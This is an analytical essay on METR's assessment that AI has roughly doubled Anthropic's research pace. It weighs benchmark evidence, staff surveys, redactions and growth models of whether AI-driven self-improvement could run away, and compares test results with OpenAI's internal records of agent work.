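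METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. One possible cause is hiring. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, counts 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment, two of whom mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor, and the other one of the two biggest. As with compute, steady growth in staff would not produce an acceleration, so hiring matters only if it sped up or the new people were unusually good.

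Another possible cause is secret. The published text quotes one researcher as saying "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]", so at least one person with inside knowledge prefers an explanation other than AI.

The timing supports METR's caution. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so it can hardly have caused faster progress in October. dprkay also expects a long delay before a better model speeds up research, because researchers need to learn how to use the model well and training its successor takes time.

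### Step three: the guess of 80%

Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that perhaps about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. METR reasons partly by elimination, since progress has accelerated, compute did not cause the acceleration, and AI use has grown enormously. METR also found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

Elimination is a weak method when the list of causes may be incomplete, because METR would tend to attribute to AI whatever it failed to trace to another cause. "Consistent with" is also a modest claim, since the same interviews might be consistent with an uplift of 1.3 or 3. METR itself calls the 80% substantially uncertain.

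Even if the 80% figure is correct, AI's added help has less than doubled the pace of progress. If the pace rises from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without that help. Progress is therefore about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would have been. The next table repeats the calculation for the rest of METR's range and for a smaller share.

| Pace now, compared with before | Effect of AI if it caused 80% of the rise | Effect of AI if it caused 50% of the rise |
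|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |

These figures leave out any help AI gave before October 2025. They also assume that progress would otherwise have continued at its old pace. If research had become harder in the meantime, progress without AI would have slowed, and AI's effect would be larger than the table shows.

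If METR is right that other causes produced much of the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI produced most of it in October 2026, then either those other causes faded just as AI took over, or the pace kept rising over the year, from less than 1.9 times the old rate to more than that. dprkay favours a rising pace, with about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and about twice the old rate only recently. METR says its estimate could be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have increased again.

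### How much the estimate depends on the analysis

The estimate of 1.9 depends on the analyst's choices, such as which models to include. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR evidently finds the lowest results implausible, since the range it would find unsurprising starts at 1.3, but a reader who trusts other choices could reasonably believe that little has changed.

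When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. It offers two explanations for the difference:

- Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.
- Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so that their scores are a poorer guide to real ability than Anthropic's.

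Anthropic's 1.9 is exaggerated if the earlier scores were too low, whereas the industry's 1.4 is distorted if other developers tune their models more. METR also thinks Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been abnormally low, which would inflate the ratio.

Epoch AI's public index suggests a smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the index rose by about 19 points a year, compared with about 15 before, and some of that difference may come from Epoch's change of method. METR's time horizons for public models show no clear speed-up in 2026. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, explains the gap by arguing that the acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included. That may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5 reported 1.7 without METR's additional models.

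### A jump with Mythos

The same scores could also reflect a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a smaller change in slope. To explore this, dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. With a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the slope before. If the faster slope begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use it, the ratio is 1.69.

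dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29 index points a year. An acceleration of 1.9 then implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. The three possible readings of the chart lead to different forecasts.

| What happened | Gain over the next year |
|---|---|
| Only a jump, then the old slope | 15 points |
| A jump, then 1.63 times the old slope | about 25 points |
| No jump, but 1.9 times the old slope | 29 points |

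According to dprkay, METR's assessment rules out the reading that there was only a jump. The other two readings differ by only about one point per quarter, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score, so they will be hard to tell apart for a year or more. Both imply a substantial acceleration, and even a slope 1.63 times as steep is well within METR's range.

The choice matters more for identifying the cause. A jump would fit the idea that Mythos was simply a larger model. dprkay finds it hard not to assume a jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. But the gap could also be explained without a jump if Mythos received the compute expected from the trend and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 received much less. METR presumably knows whether this is true.

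Mixing the two families of models adds to the difficulty. Opus models have recently improved by almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos models. If both trends continued, Opus would soon overtake Mythos, so dprkay suspects that Opus is catching up, partly because Anthropic can train it on Mythos's output. Catching up improves Opus but doesn't advance the frontier.

dprkay also raises the possibility that the apparent bend is noise that happens to match what people already expected. The confidence interval argues against this, because its lower end is 1.5, but the interval is only as good as the analysis behind it.

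### Well-specified tasks

METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) explains that these are tasks a program or a language model can grade. Skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept the entire finding without expecting faster change in ordinary work.

METR agrees that the index could exaggerate real improvement for this reason, but it also saw evidence that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Both can happen, depending on the kind of work. A small gain in the score can make a coding agent reliable enough for people to start using it, while a large gain on mathematics problems may hardly affect office work.

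### What Anthropic's employees say about their speed

Anthropic's employees report a far larger effect. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the most capable internal model said that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace. METR's own studies of programmers also gave it reason to distrust the polls. In an update on those studies, METR (2026) warned that developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable.

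Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company could be moving only twice as fast. Suppose 55% of the time in a research project goes on work that AI speeds up 12 times, and the other 45% goes on waiting for experiments, which AI doesn't speed up. The project then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about 0.5, of the original time. If AI sped up that work only 4 times, the project would take about 0.59 of the original time. Tripling the speedup from 4 to 12 would therefore raise the pace of research only from 1.7 to 2 times the original.

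Earlier claims of this kind also met with doubt. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity with Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, this would make AI as valuable to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking, and judged this very unlikely.

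Records of finished code are less subjective, but they measure how much code is written rather than how much productivity has improved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the figure still implies a large gain. He tried several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if a line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

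The result of a simple model of this type depends on its assumptions. In one version, output equals code^s × other work^(1 − s), where s is the importance of coding in the job. If s is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times the output. If s is one third, output only doubles. If half of the new code is also padding, the useful amount has grown only fourfold, and the gain at one third drops to 1.6 times. AI tends to write long code, so the assumption about quality is the one a skeptic should question.

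### Anthropic's own account during 2026

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the dangers of its own models. One of these dangers is that AI could speed up AI research so much that extreme capabilities arrive suddenly. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work itself.

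The next report, published on 14 August, still rated the risk as low. But ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic was less confident in that rating than before, because Claude had saturated the company's best tests of research tasks. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic thinks AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

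METR read a private version of the report, which was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

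Both wordings are defensible descriptions of an estimate just below 2, but they leave very different impressions. A factor of 2 also mattered for Anthropic's safety thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra went further in her own reading of the assessment. She compared it with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules for itself, and thought the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had probably been crossed already.

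In September, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work Claude "led", and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. The figure measures who does the work, so it can't show how much faster the work gets done. It is compatible with what Anthropic's researchers told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and not by making fully autonomous contributions.

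The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 followed later that month, and Mowshowitz reports that it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. With the 1.7 from Haiku 5.5 and METR's 1.9, the published estimates have risen steadily. But they share most of their data, and each new one adds a few strong recent models, so they aren't three separate measurements of a rising pace. Anthropic was already reporting a substantial acceleration before METR published, so METR mainly contributed an outside check, new data and a judgment about the cause.

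Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to METR on 5 November in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stood under its safety rules.

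### The dispute over the redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The original was about 100 pages long. Mowshowitz points out that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, or what might stop progress from speeding up further. METR could publish its conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether a finding depended on them. A table in the assessment lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

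Under this arrangement, Anthropic could cut the reasons for a conclusion, but it could not turn a finding of no acceleration into a finding of a doubling. A reader who trusts METR therefore knows what METR believes and roughly how strongly, but can't check whether METR weighed the evidence well, or whether the secret factor explains a fifth of the acceleration or half of it.

Skeptics object that this leaves the public with a conclusion but no evidence, at a time when Anthropic was about to sell shares. Brinsa's main complaint is the gap between public and private knowledge, and the difference between the two versions of the August report is a good example. METR largely concedes the point, writing that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal for such an important question.

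McCandlish defended the cuts while accepting that they make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he argued that the information is commercially sensitive and that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR worries about. The second argument is sound for details of training methods but less convincing for facts such as how quickly the staff grew, which would help outsiders judge the cause of the speed-up without teaching a competitor much.

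Mowshowitz suspects that the hidden evidence makes the case stronger, and that the published part is only what METR was allowed to use. METR's own description supports this less than he suggests. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Reading the missing pages might make someone more convinced or less. Mowshowitz backs a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which would let at least a few more people read those pages.

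## Judging whether the speed-up will feed on itself

If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, the extra speed could be a one-time gain that fades as researchers use up the easy discoveries, or the start of a loop in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. The two would look much the same in the first year. Economists have a condition for telling them apart, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to apply it using published data. It estimates that the loop has a little over half the strength it would need to sustain itself, but a reasonable change to one input reverses that result.

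### The condition for a runaway loop

Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same level of ability. In the standard model, which the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s to study economic growth, the growth rate of A depends on two things:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is below 1, researchers duplicate one another's work, and if it is above 1, they make one another more productive. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the pace that the same effort can achieve.

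Now suppose AI does all the research, and effort grows in proportion to A because more efficient software lets the same chips do more research. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If λ is smaller, growth slows, and if the two are equal, A grows exponentially.

With β = 1 and λ = 1.3, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so the next doubling takes about 0.81 times as long. With λ = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes six.

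| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.3 | 6 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 28 |
| λ = 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| λ = 0.7 | 6 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 13.8 | 39 | 182 |

The doubling times in the first row shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings take only about 32 months. No real system can become infinitely efficient, so the model must fail before then, but it describes an explosion up to that point. In the last row, growth never stops, but a thousandfold improvement takes fifteen years.

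The last row also assumes that people and new chips add nothing. But both are growing, and a loop too weak to run away can still make progress much faster. Suppose each 1% improvement in software eventually leads, through better AI researchers, to another 0.5%. That leads to another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. A loop of strength 0.5 therefore doubles the pace of software progress for as long as the other inputs keep growing at their old rate. In general, a loop of strength s multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − s), and at s = 1 the sum has no limit. In the simple model, s is λ/β.

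A one-time gain, by contrast, speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose λ and β are both 1, people do the research, and both their effort and software efficiency triple every year. If an AI tool doubles the effort once and never improves again, the pace of progress doubles immediately. But the extra discoveries make the remaining ones harder, so the pace falls to 1.2 times the old one after a year and 1.06 times after two. The developer ends up permanently about seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been.

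### Experiments, human tasks and other limits

The assumption that research effort grows in proportion to A makes the feedback loop look more likely, because research also needs compute for experiments, and better AI researchers don't add chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, and that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

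Suppose effort equals labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3). If compute is fixed and AI labour grows in proportion to A, effort grows only as A^(1/3). Even with λ = 1.3 and β = 1, each doubling of A takes nearly one and a half times as long as the last. More efficient training should lessen this slowdown by reducing the compute that some experiments need. But if every experiment needs a fixed amount of compute, extra researchers would soon be unable to run any. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well labour can replace compute was inconclusive.

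Software may also depend on compute because some training methods work well only at large scale. Discovering them faster doesn't help a developer that lacks the chips to use them. But developers may have found such methods because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would look for methods that suit it.

Tasks that only people can do also limit the speed-up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the rest. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes some tasks that may remain. Its researchers gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute and model use. The papers' authors rejected both results.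 The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data.

AI may also improve only some parts of the training process. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a stage that AI can improve and half from a stage that it can't. Doubling the efficiency of the first stage cuts the total cost to 75% of the original, a second doubling cuts it to 62.5%, and no number of doublings can bring it below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. The condition for a runaway loop can hold during the spurt and then stop holding when the second stage dominates the cost.

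Going around the loop also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, argues that this generation time strongly affects growth and that researchers have neglected it. It also finds that growth towards infinity at a definite date is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. In the first row of the table above, the tenth doubling takes less than a month. If developers can't train and test a new model in less than a month, the doublings stop getting shorter. Growth is then exponential, though still alarmingly fast at a thousandfold every ten months.

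Revenue that pays for more chips makes a runaway loop more likely. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the revenue loop and the software loop add together, so a software loop of strength 0.6 and a revenue loop of strength 0.5 would be enough for a runaway. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions skeptics who think Anthropic's progress comes from compute spending that is growing even faster.

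### What follows if ideas get harder to find

Skeptics often point to other industries, where research has become steadily less productive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity falls by around 10% a year, averaged across firms. Its best-known example is computer chips, where progress stayed steady at 35% a year but the effective number of researchers needed to sustain it grew nearly twentyfold after 1971, according to New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder*.

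These figures show that β is greater than zero, which is not enough to stop a loop. When progress is steady, the model implies that λ/β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort on chips rose twentyfold over four or five decades, or about 6% to 8% a year, so λ/β for chips is roughly between 4 and 6. If faster chips had supplied research effort in proportion to their speed, and nothing else had held them back, the industry would have easily met the condition for an explosion, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

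Garicano and Imas apply the skeptics' argument to AI itself. They compare AI progress with the rising research spending behind it, and they also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

They are probably right that ideas are getting harder to find, but we can't infer from this whether the loop can run away. If people's research effort triples every year and the capability index rises in a straight line, each index point takes three times as much effort as it did a year earlier, whether λ is 1.3 or 0.7. The two cases differ in how many points each tripling of effort yields. Spending is also a rough measure of effort because it depends on prices. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index suits AI research, in which compute quickly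 gets cheaper and wages don't.

### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities: the return to research (λ/β), the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from more efficient software. A product above 1 means progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing.

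They set the return to research at 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. They take the third quantity from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which each tenfold increase in compute goes with a gain of about 15 points, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They assume that a tenfold gain in software efficiency raises the index as much as a tenfold gain in compute.

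They have almost no data on the second quantity, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more index point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

For comparison, Anthropic's staff said that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, so spreading the fourfold gain over those 16 points gives ln(4)/16, or about 9% a point. At that rate, the feedback loop has a strength of about 0.56, which is too weak to cause runaway acceleration but strong enough to more than double the pace of software progress while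 other inputs grow.

The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also combine the productivity gain from Mythos Preview with the score of Opus 4.8, a weaker model. If Mythos Preview was as capable as Claude Fable 5, the score rose by about 21 points and productivity by only 7% a point. The staff were also judging their own productivity, whereas the condition concerns all research effort, including experiments.

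But an average can also hide a recent rise. If the first eight points together made the staff only 20% more productive and the last eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the last eight raised productivity by 15%, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

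The threshold is no more certain, because it relies on a 2024 estimate that software efficiency triples each year, which covers only pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues cite broader estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year. The next table shows the threshold for these figures, and for research effort that grows faster than they assumed.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain in effort needed per index point |
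|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, a gain of 9% per point is already enough for a runaway loop. If research effort grows fivefold, the gain would have to more than double. Research effort may well be growing faster than before, because developers now spend much more on AI agents. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

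Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain in effort without staff surveys. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents by γ, the value of better agents relative to more agents. They put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so one more index point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more agents. At the higher value, the gain would reach the 15% threshold only if agents accounted for about half of research spending. At the lower value, it would fall just short even if a company spent its whole research budget on agents. This favours the skeptics, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that their figure for γ is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. Also, no company publishes the share of its research spending that goes on running agents.

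Two of the paper's authors work at METR. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. METR considers the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and says it can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues to argue that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Their numbers give a gap of that size if labour makes up a third of research effort. Making staff four times as productive then multiplies effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is a gain of about 3% per point, a fifth of the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. If staff are really only twice as productive, the gain is 1.4% per point, about a tenth of the threshold.

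Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI, expects it to do so eventually without human help, and thinks it is already superhuman in narrow, easily checked fields. But he mainly argues that full automation would not remove diminishing returns. If each new discovery is hard enough to find, progress could still slow at a company with no human researchers. The growth model supports this argument, since all the research in the λ = 0.7 row is automated. Naam thinks a runaway loop would require a major conceptual breakthrough.

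He also argues that automation is further away than benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's internal records, models completed, without human intervention, 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Research projects consist of many such tasks in a row. If failures are independent, a model with that success rate would get through ten of them without help only about one time in five. Anthropic's figures show Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks, but completing none autonomously.

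In October, Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* extended the argument to large groups of agents. He finds that adding agents helps to solve many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Agents also showed diminishing returns in the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR researchers found that agents made cheap improvements at first but levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The Speedrun evidence is thin because the agents' results come from a single run.

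Naam's estimate is hard to reconcile with METR's finding at Anthropic. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, its strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI should make software progress only 11% to 25% faster in the long run. Overall progress should be only 5% to 10% faster, because it also depends on growing compute. METR's guess about AI's share implies that overall progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's added help. If software supplies 41% of progress without AI, software progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast, which in the long run requires a loop strength of 0.6.

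Either METR has overestimated AI's contribution, or Naam has underestimated the loop, or much of Anthropic's gain is temporary. The last possibility deserves more attention, because a sudden improvement in AI tools can double the pace for a while even if the loop is weak, as the one-time gain did in the growth model. Naam wrote in September, before METR's assessment came out, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

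### The case for a stronger loop

Patel uses mathematics to argue against relying on past averages. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later OpenAI's system solved a Millennium Prize problem. An estimate of AI's usefulness to mathematicians based on the first two of those years would have missed the change. Patel expects AI research to follow the same pattern. He thinks much of it consists of easy gains nobody has made yet, and that AI can find them through extreme persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Automated engineers would also build tens of thousands of times more practice environments for reinforcement learning.

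In the growth model, this means that each index point adds much more research effort once AI matches the best researchers. The average of the past two years would then be a poor guide to later gains. But Patel's figures are clearer evidence of a large gain in speed than of a feedback loop. Suppose automated researchers each do 50 times as much work as the people they replace, while compute stays fixed and labour makes up a third of effort. Effort then rises by a factor of 50^(1/3), or about 3.7. That would transform the field for a year or two, but the effect would fade, as with any one-time gain, unless each new generation of AI brought another large increase.

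His remark about easy gains also supports both sides. If AI succeeds mainly by collecting easy gains, it will run out of them, as the agents in the NanoGPT experiment seem to have done. An optimist can answer that a more capable model finds gains its predecessor missed, so the supply of easy gains depends on how capable the model is. That is a good reply, and it means the important quantity is how much further each new model gets before it levels off.

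METR's assessment of Anthropic supports the optimists more directly. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, and it had seen internal data that Naam and Cunningham had not. But failing to find a bottleneck is weaker evidence than measuring the feedback loop, and a one-time gain could hide a weak loop for a year. The two METR researchers who worked on the economics paper had taken a similar view in July. They discussed shortages of data, compute and experiments, and did not think the evidence for any of them was overwhelming.

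Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, also take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, and wrote a paper on it in September 2026 with Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others. Hinton and Bengio don't work for the companies concerned, so the idea is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch. Their agreement doesn't show how large the effect would be, though, and experts who take the idea seriously still disagree widely about that. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports 2025 estimates, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 20.

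The same article mentions a scenario from Tom Davidson of Forethought in which capabilities increase a thousandfold in a single year. If this means software efficiency, it requires ten doublings. Even with λ = 1.3 and β = 1, ten doublings would fit into a year only if the first took about two and a half months. Davidson's scenario therefore needs a fast first doubling or a stronger feedback loop, as well as enough compute to test the discoveries.

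### Observations that would separate the two sides

Anthropic's pace over the next two years would be a good test, especially if its staff or compute starts to grow faster or slower. The prediction for each strength of the loop assumes that the strength stays constant.

| Strength of the loop | Software progress while staff and compute keep growing | Software progress if they stop growing |
|---|---|---|
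| 0.1 to 0.2 (Naam) | Most of the speed-up fades within a year or two | Slows sharply |
| About 0.6 | Settles at two to three times the pace without AI | Slows, but more gradually |
| Above 1 | Keeps getting faster | Still gets faster |

The last column separates the two sides most clearly, so a shortage of chips or an agreed limit on training compute could be informative. If a developer's staff and compute stopped growing but its models still improved at an increasing rate, that would be very strong evidence that the loop sustained itself. A slowdown would be weaker evidence against the optimists, because limited compute might have held back experiments that automated researchers needed.

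Developers could measure the loop sooner than that. They could randomly assign researchers to use either a new model or the previous one, then compare the two groups' results. If the new model scores two index points higher, the group using it would have to get about 30% more research done for the loop to reach the central threshold, or about 15% more if software efficiency is growing tenfold a year. The comparison has to cover finished research, not just code. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheaper survey, which asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would hardly help, adding many automated researchers won't start an intelligence explosion.

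Little of this information is public. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research AI automates, how much compute AI-directed experiments use, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas. No disclosed system sets its own research agenda. A system that did would show that AI had taken over a task that now needs people, but each new discovery could still take longer and cost more than the last.

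Outsiders can repeat the NanoGPT experiment with each new model. If newer agents level off at the same point and only reach it sooner, the gains are probably running out. If each generation gets further than the last before levelling off, and the improvement between generations doesn't shrink, Patel's comparison with mathematics becomes much more convincing.

It also matters which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues show that a loop needs only the narrow skills that produce better algorithms, so AI could rapidly get better at optimising code and proving theorems while other abilities lag. They consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. Even broad abilities would meet obstacles outside the laboratory. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano says AI might invent many promising cancer drugs, but each would still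 need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval.

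## Checking test results against real work

On METR's tests, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, like Claude Opus 4.6, should complete about 70% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. Eight months after that model came out, agents inside OpenAI completed only 46% of the tasks of that length that researchers gave them. Skeptics take this gap as proof that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do, and they are right. It is harder to tell whether benchmarks also exaggerate how fast AI is improving, because the answer depends on the success rate one requires.

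### OpenAI's records of its researchers' work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from 18 November 2026, reports that agents' unaided success rate rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The next table combines OpenAI's examples with two from a Russian account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

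| Task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run and serve models | 25% |

Broader categories show the same pattern, with agents doing best at watching and explaining and worst at building things that other people will depend on. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

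OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report that the November one builds on, explains how the company judged such tasks. The tasks came from the researchers' real use of coding agents. An AI classifier decided whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, as well as data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

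If the November figures come from the same method, nobody timed a person on these tasks, and one AI system graded the work of another. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better than they are, because the results of open-ended work are the hardest to judge. Requiring agents to finish alone has the opposite effect. In September, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. An agent that works well for six hours and needs one correction is useful to a researcher, but the task doesn't count as an unaided success.

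Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in those choices. If agents succeed at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, their average success rate rises from 36% to 52% when the easier kind grows from a fifth of the work to half, even if the agents haven't improved. The September report gives a reason to suspect such a shift. Technical help and the monitoring of runs, both of which agents do well, were among the categories in which agent use grew most between January and August. But researchers were also delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate. Without March success rates for each kind of task, we can't tell how much of the gain came from better models.

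### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

Naam used these records, and similar data Google published for its Gemini 4 Argon model, to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. He compared the 80% horizon of agents working inside a company with the horizon expected from their model's ECI score. For matched models, the expected horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

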